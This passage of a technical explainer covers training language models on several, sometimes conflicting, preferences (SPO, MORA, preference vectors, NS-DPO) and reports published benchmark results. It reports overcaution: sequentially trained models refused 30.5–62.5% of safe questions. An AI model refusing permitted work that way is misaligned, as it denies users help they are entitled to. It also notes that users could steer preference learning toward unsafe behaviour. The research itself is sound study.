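The new preference decides which answer is $y_w$. The term $\alpha\beta\phi_1$ is a fixed number for each comparison, positive if the first stage also favoured $y_w$ and negative if it favoured $y_l$. Computing it requires the log-probabilities of the new answers under $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$, but not the old comparisons.

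Each comparison changes the policy with a strength proportional to

$$\sigma(\alpha\beta\phi_1 - \beta\phi_2).$$

At the start of the second stage, $\phi_2$ is zero, and DPO would give every comparison a weight of 0.50. SPO raises the weight to 0.73 if the earlier-preference term is +1 and lowers it to 0.27 if the term is −1. The policy therefore learns faster from comparisons where the two preferences agree and more slowly from those where they conflict.

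A term that large requires a strong first stage, with a DPO margin of 10 at Lou and colleagues' usual setting of $\alpha = 0.1$. If the new comparisons had the average harmlessness margins that Bhandari and colleagues measured, the weights would be 0.52 and 0.48 for HH-RLHF, barely different from DPO, but 0.80 and 0.20 for PKU-SafeRLHF.

### Why this is a soft priority

The threshold $H_1$ doesn't appear in the loss. In the exact solution, $\alpha$ would take whatever value kept the earlier reward at or above $H_1$, and would be zero if the policy met the threshold without it. SPO fixes $\alpha$ in advance, which turns the threshold rule into a weighted trade-off. When a comparison contradicts the earlier preference, training still pushes the policy towards the newly preferred answer, but less strongly.

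Suppose the starting model is indifferent between a cautious answer and a complete one, with $\beta = 1$, and the cautious answer scores 2 points higher on harmlessness. The reference $\pi_1$ already contains this reward once, and SPO adds it again with weight $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the cautious answer's total advantage is 2.2 points. If physicians favour the complete answer by 1 point, the ideal policy gives the cautious answer 77% of the time. That share falls to 31% if they favour the complete answer by 3 points, and to 6% at 5 points. Keeping it at 77% at 5 points would require raising $\alpha$ to 2.1. Lou and colleagues propose a version of SPO that makes this adjustment by solving for $\alpha$ as a multiplier, but they used a fixed $\alpha$ in their main experiments.

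A threshold is also hard to define on these rewards. DPO's implicit reward has an unknown constant for each prompt, and SPO has no equivalent of Dai and colleagues' safety labels to show where the acceptable region begins.

The same arithmetic gives the order of priority that SPO implies over a longer sequence. If every stage reaches its ideal policy with the same $\alpha$, the final policy after $n$ stages weights reward $i$ by

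$$1 + (n-i)\,\alpha.$$

With four stages and $\alpha = 0.1$, the weights are 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, so the earliest preference ranks highest, but only slightly. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives sequential DPO, where all four weights are 1, so ideal training would treat the preferences equally. In practice, sequential DPO often favours the last preference, because real training doesn't reach the ideal policy and each stage uses only its own comparisons.

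Like CPPO, SPO applies its limits only to the current stage's prompts. This does little harm when the same answers are ranked on both qualities, as in Lou and colleagues' main dataset, but it would leave the hospital's refusals poorly protected.

### What SPO preserved

Lou and colleagues trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on 26,900 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. For the main test, they sharpened the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness by adding refusals that were completely harmless but unhelpful. The models learned helpfulness first and harmlessness second. GPT-4 then compared SPO's answers with those of other methods on prompts from the two parts of HH-RLHF, and the table shows how often SPO won.

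| Opponent | 7B: helpful prompts | 7B: harmless prompts | 13B: helpful prompts | 13B: harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO in sequence, unprotected | 81.5% | 41.9% | 81.5% | 57.5% |
| DPO on mixed data | 87.3% | 57.7% | 59.9% | 58.6% |
| Safe RLHF | 77.7% | 58.1% | 82.8% | 53.1% |
| RLHF with fixed weights | 80.8% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 75.0% |
| DPO on helpfulness only | 47.9% | 63.3% | 47.2% | 76.1% |
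| DPO on harmlessness only | 64.6% | 48.1% | 64.0% | 51.8% |

At 7 billion parameters, SPO was far more helpful than sequential DPO without protection against forgetting, but did worse on harmlessness, the preference trained last. On each preference, it came close to the model trained on that preference alone. At 13 billion parameters, SPO beat sequential DPO on both helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, but its answers weren't necessarily safer. The judge's score on harmlessness prompts also covered language quality and understanding of the request, and Lou and colleagues report that the larger sequential DPO model had collapsed into extremely simple, harmless replies.

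The mixed-data baseline is too weak to show whether joint training would have done as well. It ranked harmless answers above harmful ones, but when both answers were harmless it chose the winner at random, whereas under a priority order the more helpful answer should win.

Lou and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ in the 7-billion-parameter model and measured the results with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. Higher values are better in both rows.

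| $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (trained first) | 1.42 | 6.53 | 6.82 | 6.93 | 7.05 | 7.13 |
| Harmlessness (trained second) | 2.29 | 1.30 | 1.18 | 0.22 | −0.74 | −1.42 |

The first step, from 0 to 0.05, brought nine-tenths of the gain in helpfulness. Further increases added little and greatly reduced harmlessness. The jump was more sudden than the ideal solution would suggest, since its weight on helpfulness rises only from 1 to 1.05. Perhaps a small correction was enough to stop the model from defaulting to refusals. In a related test on 200 safe questions, the model trained with sequential DPO refused between 30.5% and 62.5% over five passes through the harmlessness data, while the model trained with SPO refused none.

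On the unaltered data, the researchers reversed the order and trained harmlessness first. SPO then beat sequential DPO 76.9% of the time on harmless prompts and 53.1% on helpful ones, so protecting harmlessness did not visibly reduce helpfulness. In both orders, SPO's advantage was largest on the preference trained first.

A test with four artificial preferences shows the effect over more stages. Each preference favoured answers that contained a particular marker. An answer could contain all four markers, so no trade-off was necessary.

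| Method | First marker | Second | Third | Fourth | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential DPO | 10.7% | 1.3% | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |
| SPO | 98.0% | 77.7% | 64.7% | 83.3% | 50.3% |

Sequential DPO kept only the last preference. The first three SPO scores were in the order expected from the ideal weights, but half the answers lacked at least one marker.

SPO's gains were smaller on real preferences. After training on four qualities from HelpSteer2, SPO beat sequential DPO 57.3% of the time on helpfulness, 55.3% on correctness, 57.6% on coherence and 49.4% on verbosity.

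### In order or all together?

Lou and colleagues compared SPO mainly with other sequences, so their results don't show whether training in order is a good idea. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, tested DPO training with and without an order on a version of Llama 3.

They took harmful requests from SafeRLHF and ordinary ones from HelpSteer2, and had the model write 16, 32 or 64 answers to each. The preferred answer was the safe one with the highest reward. The rejected answer was the lowest-scoring unsafe one, or the lowest-scoring safe one if every answer was safe. The table shows the rate of harmless answers to dangerous requests and the win rate for helpfulness.

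| Training | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Harmlessness only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| In sequence, 16 answers per prompt | 99.8% | 39.6% |
| Together, 16 answers | 99.5% | 54.4% |
| In sequence, 32 answers | 97.9% | 34.4% |
| Together, 32 answers | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| In sequence, 64 answers | 97.5% | 46.4% |
| Together, 64 answers | 99.4% | 54.3% |

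Training on both preferences together scored 8 to 19 points higher on helpfulness than training on them in sequence, with almost the same harmlessness. LifeAlign also found that joint training did much better than sequential training without protection against forgetting. Judging by the scores, harmlessness seems to have come last in the sequence. Joint training reduced the conflict between the two preferences but didn't remove it, since the model still ended about 14 points less helpful than one trained on helpfulness alone.

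Training on the preferences together was much less effective with ordinary comparisons. When Huang and colleagues mixed published SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback data, plain DPO produced harmless answers only 56.2% of the time. In a three-stage sequence that also included truthfulness, the figure was 52.7%. How a developer builds the comparisons can evidently matter more than whether the model trains on them together.

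Huang and colleagues propose that the prompts restrict what a model can learn. A purely dangerous request leaves little room for a useful answer, and over 30% of the model's answers to such requests received the lowest helpfulness score. Writing more answers to the same requests didn't change this. Their method, MORA, therefore has a language model combine a dangerous request with an ordinary one. For example, the combined prompt might request help with a spreadsheet and then a way to poison someone. The model being trained can help with the spreadsheet while refusing to help with the poisoning.

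MORA keeps a combined prompt only if it produces both safe and unsafe answers, and pairs the best safe answer with the worst unsafe one. Trained on these pairs, the Llama model reached 99.7% harmlessness and 76.6% helpfulness after the three-stage sequence, and 96.5% and 79.1% when it learned two preferences together. Sequential training no longer had an obvious disadvantage, though the two runs aren't a controlled comparison. The harmlessness figures are probably overstated, because Llama Guard, the classifier that scored the final answers, also selected the training answers.

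No experiment here tests SPO against well-constructed joint training on the same comparisons. The evidence favours joint training when a developer has all the data. SPO is more useful when the earlier comparisons are no longer available but the earlier models are.

### Training order and priority order

If nothing protects earlier preferences, the last one trained often dominates, whatever its intended priority. In Huang and colleagues' three-stage runs, which trained harmlessness first, plain DPO left the Llama model far less harmless than it had been after training on harmlessness alone.

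But the preference learned last doesn't always take priority, as Bhandari and colleagues' results for harmlessness showed. A developer therefore can't reliably put the most important preference first in priority just by training it last. Doing so can also make a model refuse many safe questions, as Lou and colleagues' sequentially trained model did.

SPO reverses the usual bias by giving extra weight to earlier preferences, which is a problem if the order of training doesn't match the intended ranking. In Lou and colleagues' test of $\alpha$, helpfulness came first, so protecting it more strongly made the model less harmless. The hospital's assistant also learned helpfulness first, then harmlessness, then medicine. If $\alpha$ were 0.1 throughout, the ideal weights would be 1.2 for helpfulness, 1.1 for harmlessness and 1 for medicine, which puts helpfulness above harmlessness. The developer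 could give each earlier preference its own $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness would change the weights to 1, 2 and 1.

Protecting earlier preferences more strongly in SPO didn't guarantee their priority. Huang and colleagues gave all the preferences equal weight in SPO, which protects earlier ones more than $\alpha = 0.1$ does. On HelpSteer2, harmlessness in Mistral ended at 84.0%, compared with 39.2% for plain DPO, while truthfulness, the last preference, fell from 66.0% to 56.3%. But on UltraFeedback, harmlessness in Llama reached only 58.4%, the same SPO score that *OrthAlign* reports.

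A developer can also build the ranking of preferences into the comparisons or the reward, which makes the order of training matter less. Huang and colleagues did this by choosing the highest-scoring answer among the safe ones, which applies a threshold rule to each comparison. Similarly, the combined reward in *Nemotron-Cascade* is zero for answers that break a constraint. For the hospital, safety reviewers could first mark which answers to a clinical question are acceptable, and physicians could then rank only those. A model trained on these comparisons would learn to prefer the most useful acceptable answer. The comparisons would still need to include requests where harm is possible, such as a question about a lethal dose, because the two preferences would rarely conflict on ordinary clinical questions.

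## How can a model learn preferences that cannot all be satisfied at once?

Suppose emergency physicians prefer the shorter of two answers to a question about a drug's risks, and hospital lawyers prefer the longer one. No ranking of the two answers can agree with both groups, so this is a conflict rather than interference.

Let $m$ be the short answer's score minus the long one's. If a reward model learns from $n_P$ physicians' comparisons and $n_L$ lawyers' comparisons, its total loss is

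$$-\,n_P \log \sigma(m) - n_L \log \sigma(-m),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(m) = n_P/(n_P + n_L)$. With equal numbers, $m$ is zero, the same indifference that joint training produced in the earlier example with two weights. The ideal policy for that reward gives the two answers in the same proportion as the reference model did.

Training in sequence favours whichever group came last. If the model learns from the physicians until $m = 2$ and then from the lawyers until $m = -2$, its predicted probability for the physicians' preference falls from 0.88 to 0.12. The probabilities for the two groups' preferences always add up to 1, so the final average is 0.50 whether the model gives them equal probability or gives all of it to the lawyers' preference. Distinguishing these cases requires a separate score for each group.

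When the groups differ in size, a policy can exaggerate the majority's preference. If 70% of the comparisons come from physicians, $m$ converges to $\log(7/3) = 0.85$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the ideal policy gives the short answer 99.98% of the time. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) treats this dominance as a flaw in the training objective, since it occurs even when each group is consistent. In its controlled experiment, learning each group's reward separately narrowed the gaps between groups.

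*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) weights the feedback so that the people who gave it match a representative panel. This could correct a 70% majority that exists only because physicians were easier to recruit. But a single reward would still have to rank one answer above the other.

### Three ways to keep both

A developer can tell the model whose preference applies by adding a context $c$ to the reward, so that $r(x,y)$ becomes $r(x,c,y)$. The two groups' comparisons no longer conflict, as in the earlier example with separate weights for medical and legal answers. The context might be a label in the prompt, a written profile or a list of numbers that represents the user.

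Another option is to train a separate adapter or prompt on each preference set and select one for each conversation. This protects the earlier adapters, but Chen and colleagues point out that isolating them can also weaken transfer, because what the model learns from one group doesn't help it with the next.

The developer can also combine the weights of separately trained models.

| Approach | What the developer stores | What must be known at the time of use | If the context is unknown |
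|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the context | One model, plus a label or profile for each user or group | The label or profile | The model asks, guesses or uses a default |
| Select an adapter or prompt | The base model and one adapter or prompt per preference | Which one to use | A classifier guesses, or the base model answers alone |
| Combine models | One set of weights, or weight changes, per preference | How much each preference should count | The developer applies a fixed mixture |

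All of these methods still need information about the user. If the model has to guess and 70% of its users are physicians, always giving the short answer pleases the most people but fails every lawyer. Selecting the wrong adapter also gives users the answer they don't want. A fixed mixture fails less severely, but it may make the model indifferent between the two answers again. Sometimes a third answer can satisfy both groups, such as one that gives the main risk first and the full discussion below it, but the model won't learn to write it from comparisons of the original two answers.

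Conditioning can also fail when a model learns preferences in sequence. All the contexts share one set of weights, so training on lawyers' comparisons can change the answers that physicians get, even if every prompt has the right label.

### Averaging weights

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one model per reward, all from the same starting point, and then averaged their weights:

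$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i\, \theta_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i = 1.$$

To choose the proportions $\lambda_i$, the developer tries several mixtures on validation prompts and keeps the one that scores best on the user's reward. This requires a way to measure what the user wants, but no further training. The older approach is to mix the rewards and train a new model for each mixture. With two rewards and proportions in steps of 0.1, that takes 11 training runs, compared with two for a soup.

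Averaging the weights of several neural networks doesn't always give a useful model. Rame and colleagues rely on the hypothesis that the averaged model scores at least as well on each reward as the original models do on average. They argue that this is likely when the models start from the same pre-trained weights, because their weights then stay close together. The hypothesis fails for networks trained from scratch.

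They tested the method on LLaMA-7B with LoRA adapters and PPO. For summaries, one reward model measured completeness and another factual accuracy. Varying $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 produced a range of trade-offs close to those from mixed rewards. On news articles, the area between each range of trade-offs and an ideal point (smaller is better) was 0.367 for soups and 0.340 for mixed rewards. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for soups and 1.186 for mixed rewards.

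A summary can be both complete and accurate, though, so these rewards don't contradict each other. When preferences do directly contradict each other, averaging has the same effect as joint training. If the physicians' model has a weight of 2 on brevity and the lawyers' model has a weight of −2, an equal mixture of the two has a weight of zero.

### Preference vectors

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, add changes in the weights to a base model, so the proportions no longer have to sum to one. They start with a base model trained on worked examples and use DPO to train two copies for each preference. One learns from the original comparisons and the other from the same comparisons with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. The preference vector is the difference between the two sets of weights:

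$$\phi_{\text{helpful}} = \theta_{\text{helpful}+} - \theta_{\text{helpful}-}.$$

Harmlessness gets a vector in the same way, and the final model is

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_{\text{helpful}}\,\phi_{\text{helpful}} + \eta_{\text{harmless}}\,\phi_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Each scale $\eta$ sets the strength of one preference, and a negative value reverses that preference. Changing the scales takes seconds and needs no graphics processor. Liang and colleagues set both scales to 1 after trying a range of values on validation data.

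The earlier example with two weights shows why the scales matter. Starting from zero, training on A alone until its margin is 2 changes the weights by $(2,0)$, and training on B alone changes them by $(-0.4, 0.8)$. The sum is $(1.6, 0.8)$, which gives A a margin of 1.6 but B a margin of zero, because neither training run could correct for the other's effect on its margin. Multiplying the changes by 1.5 and 2.5 before adding them would give $(2,2)$, which satisfies both sets. But finding these scales requires some comparisons from each set, or another way to score both preferences.

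The main experiments used comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 10 and scored from 0 to 1 how far each answer refused a harmless factual question. BFPO and "DPO, safety first" both build a ranking of the two preferences into a DPO-style loss.

| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Refusal of harmless questions | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
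| Rewarded soup | 5.81 | 8.60 | 0.19 | 31 hours |
| Safe RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 0.21 | 19 hours |
| BFPO | 5.42 | 5.94 | 0.07 | 1 hour |
| DPO, safety first | 5.60 | 6.53 | 0.07 | 1 hour |
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 0.10 | 4 hours |

Preference vectors gave the most helpful answers and came fairly close to the two RLHF methods on harmlessness. Student volunteers also found the method's answers more helpful than the soup's, with win rates of 77.5% and 38.4%. They rated the soup slightly higher on harmlessness, at 58.6% against 52.2%.

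The low refusal score probably comes more from DPO than from adding vectors. When Liang and colleagues built the vectors from PPO-trained models, the 8-billion-parameter model's refusal score rose to 0.70, far above the soup's.

They also found that the full vector worked better than the change from the original labels alone. On the same model, it raised a reward model's harmlessness score from 1.27 to 3.25 and its helpfulness score from 1.45 to 2.00. They conclude that the swapped labels add useful information, since the changes from the original and swapped labels aren't exact opposites (their cosine is about −0.7). But subtracting two changes of equal length at that angle gives a vector about 1.8 times as long as either, so a fair comparison would have scaled up the single change by the same amount.

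### Adding a preference later

To add a preference, the developer trains one more pair of models from the original base and adds the new vector to the combined model, without needing the earlier comparisons. Liang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B with two further preferences, one for psychologically supportive answers and one for honesty about uncertainty. A different reward model scored each quality, so changes are comparable only within a column.

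| Vectors added | Helpful | Harmless | Supportive | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpful, harmless | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| Helpful, harmless, supportive | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

All four scores ended above the base model's, but the earlier preferences weakened. Between the second row and the last, helpfulness lost a third of its gain and harmlessness lost 16%. Separately trained vectors therefore still interfere when they are combined, but the developer can adjust their scales or remove one at that point. Subtracting a vector restores the previous weights exactly, whereas undoing one stage of sequential training requires a saved copy of the earlier model.

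These experiments don't cover contradictory preferences. The helpfulness and harmlessness vectors point partly the same way, with cosines of 0.34 to 0.40, and Liang and colleagues cite this to explain the small trade-off between them. If the lawyers' labels were exactly the reverse of the physicians' labels, the lawyers' vector would be $-\phi_{\text{physicians}}$, and adding both vectors at equal scales would cancel them, leaving the base model. The physicians' vector needs a higher scale for physicians than for lawyers, which again requires knowing who is asking.

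An adjustable scale is also risky for a preference that should keep priority. The hospital could let users control the level of detail, but if it let them set the harmlessness scale to −1, they could make the assistant harmful.

### When people change their minds

So far, both preferences deserve to survive. A preference based on a withdrawn guideline should go, however, and plain replay would keep it alive.

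Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), which gives older comparisons less weight. If $T$ is the present and $t_i$ is the date of comparison $i$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{NS}} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T - t_i - 1} \log \sigma(\text{margin}_i), \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1,$$

where the margin is the same as in DPO. The newest comparisons have a weight of 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a comparison 50 steps older has a weight of 0.08. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the loss becomes ordinary DPO.

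In their main experiment, Son and colleagues spread 10,000 UltraFeedback comparisons over 100 time steps. To simulate a sudden change in preferences, they used one reward model, PairRM, to label the preferred answers before the change and another, ArmoRM, to label them afterwards. They varied when the change occurred and the share of comparisons on which the two reward models disagreed, then trained Llama-2-7b-chat with LoRA and tested it on ArmoRM's preferences.

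Suppose the change comes at step 81 and the judges disagree about everything. Only 20% of the comparisons then reflect current preferences, and ordinary DPO learns mostly the old ones. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the last 20 steps hold 65% of the total weight, so current preferences outweigh the old ones. In line with this, NS-DPO's accuracy stayed above 50% at every change date and level of disagreement, while DPO's fell as disagreement grew. The gap reached about 20 points when the change was late and strong. When the judges disagreed on 70% of comparisons or fewer, the two methods did about equally well.

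In one test, preferences on global issues shifted gradually from those of American survey respondents to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. NS-DPO scored above 60% and ordinary DPO around 55%. Son and colleagues also tried conditioning, by writing the time step into each prompt, but it barely helped. This was a hard test of conditioning because the model had only about 100 comparisons for each of 100 time labels and had to answer for a later date. Conditioning might work much better with two group labels and thousands of comparisons for each.

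The developer has to choose $\gamma$. In theory, the best value depends on how much preferences have changed in total, which the analysis assumes is known. In a third set of experiments, where preferences shifted suddenly from helpfulness to safety, Son and colleagues calculated $\gamma$ from the date of the change. A developer may not know that date, but $\gamma$ may not need to be precise. In a small synthetic problem, accuracy stayed above 80% for any $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 0.97.

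NS-DPO also trains on the whole dated collection at once, so it doesn't help a developer who has lost the old data. Its purpose is nearly the opposite of the protective methods', because it gives the earliest preference the least weight. SPO gives that preference the most weight, and plain replay treats stored comparisons the same at any age. However, a comparison's age is a poor guide to whether it is still valid. If each step were a week and $\gamma$ were 0.95, comparisons about refusing to help poisoners would lose 93% of their weight in a year, even though the reasons for refusing had not changed. The hospital could discount only its clinical comparisons and keep $\gamma = 1$ for those about harmlessness.

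### Following one user over time

Much of the recent work on changing preferences concerns individual users. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train a model on users' replies, without comparisons or a reward model. After a user replies, the program recalculates the probability of each token in the model's previous answer as if the model had been given the reply first. Each token's advantage is the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If the user complains, "I said YES or NO only", the extra words become less probable, so training discourages them.

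In one experiment, a simulated user preferred concise, casual answers for 250 interactions and then wanted the opposite. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model quickly reversed what it had learned. In a second experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model learned three compatible preferences in turn, over 500 interactions each. It still followed the earlier preferences strongly as it learned the later ones.

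The same method therefore dropped a contradicted preference and kept compatible ones, without instructions to do either. It also trained the model on its own answers, so the fact that it kept compatible preferences is some evidence that on-policy learning can preserve preferences as well as skills. But language models simulated the users and judged the answers, and neither experiment shows how an offline method would have performed on the same sequence.

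Other systems store the user's preferences outside the model's main weights. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an agent an explicit memory where it can add new preferences or revise outdated ones. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) writes preferences as sentences with confidence scores, though it notes that some preferences are hard to put into words. Such systems can easily forget a preference on purpose, since this only requires editing a record.

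*WASP* (2026) summarises each user in a fixed-size state that the user's device can update without rereading the full history. *COPE* (2026) combines a list of numbers for each user with weights that all users share. It reports no loss of general abilities after continual training, but this doesn't show whether one user's updates disturb another's preferences. *SPRInG* (2026) updates its adapters selectively and also retrieves past interactions. It argues that real preferences are harder to follow than the clean switches in most experiments because they drift gradually amid noise.

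### Who decides what kind of difference it is?

Suppose several physicians object when the hospital's assistant refuses to discuss lethal doses. Their objections would produce the same new comparisons in three different cases. If they are toxicologists with a lasting need that other users don't share, the model should condition on the user. If the refusals were always a mistake, the hospital should delete the comparisons that taught the model to refuse. If the rules changed last month, the hospital should discount all comparisons from before the change.

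Son and colleagues' country experiment has this ambiguity too. They treated the move from American to Japanese opinions as a change over time, so forgetting the American ones counted as success. If the developer had users in both countries, the same training would have erased the American users' views. Son and colleagues decided in advance that present preferences matter most, and they acknowledge that a model trained this way will respond to future users based on those users' past preferences.

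In Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, the user's behaviour determines which preferences the model follows. This suits style, where the user is the best judge, but they warn that the method can't distinguish benign feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. For example, a user who complains about every refusal would look like someone whose preferences had changed.

Behaviour can be hard to interpret even when nobody is trying to manipulate the model. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analysed 1,554 records of how a persona's interest in a category changed over time. In 77% of them the interest kept returning, and in 13% it faded. A few were brief spikes, which might reflect a passing need or the start of a lasting interest. Models did badly when they based an answer on an expired interest, such as planning a cruise. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey,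 still lists separating passing preferences from lasting ones as future work.

Rame and colleagues argue that having engineers settle the trade-offs before training is less transparent and unfair to marginalised groups. They would let users choose among models after training instead. Their argument is persuasive for preferences such as how long an answer should be, but much less so when one user's choice can harm somebody else. A representative panel, as in the sortition proposal, would give the public a say in such cases, though its members may not know, for example, whether a dosing guideline is out of date.

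The hospital could divide authority by subject. Users would choose the style, a medical body would decide when clinical advice is obsolete, and the hospital would be responsible for refusals. For this to work, each stored comparison needs a record of who made it and who may retire it, as well as its date and preference set.
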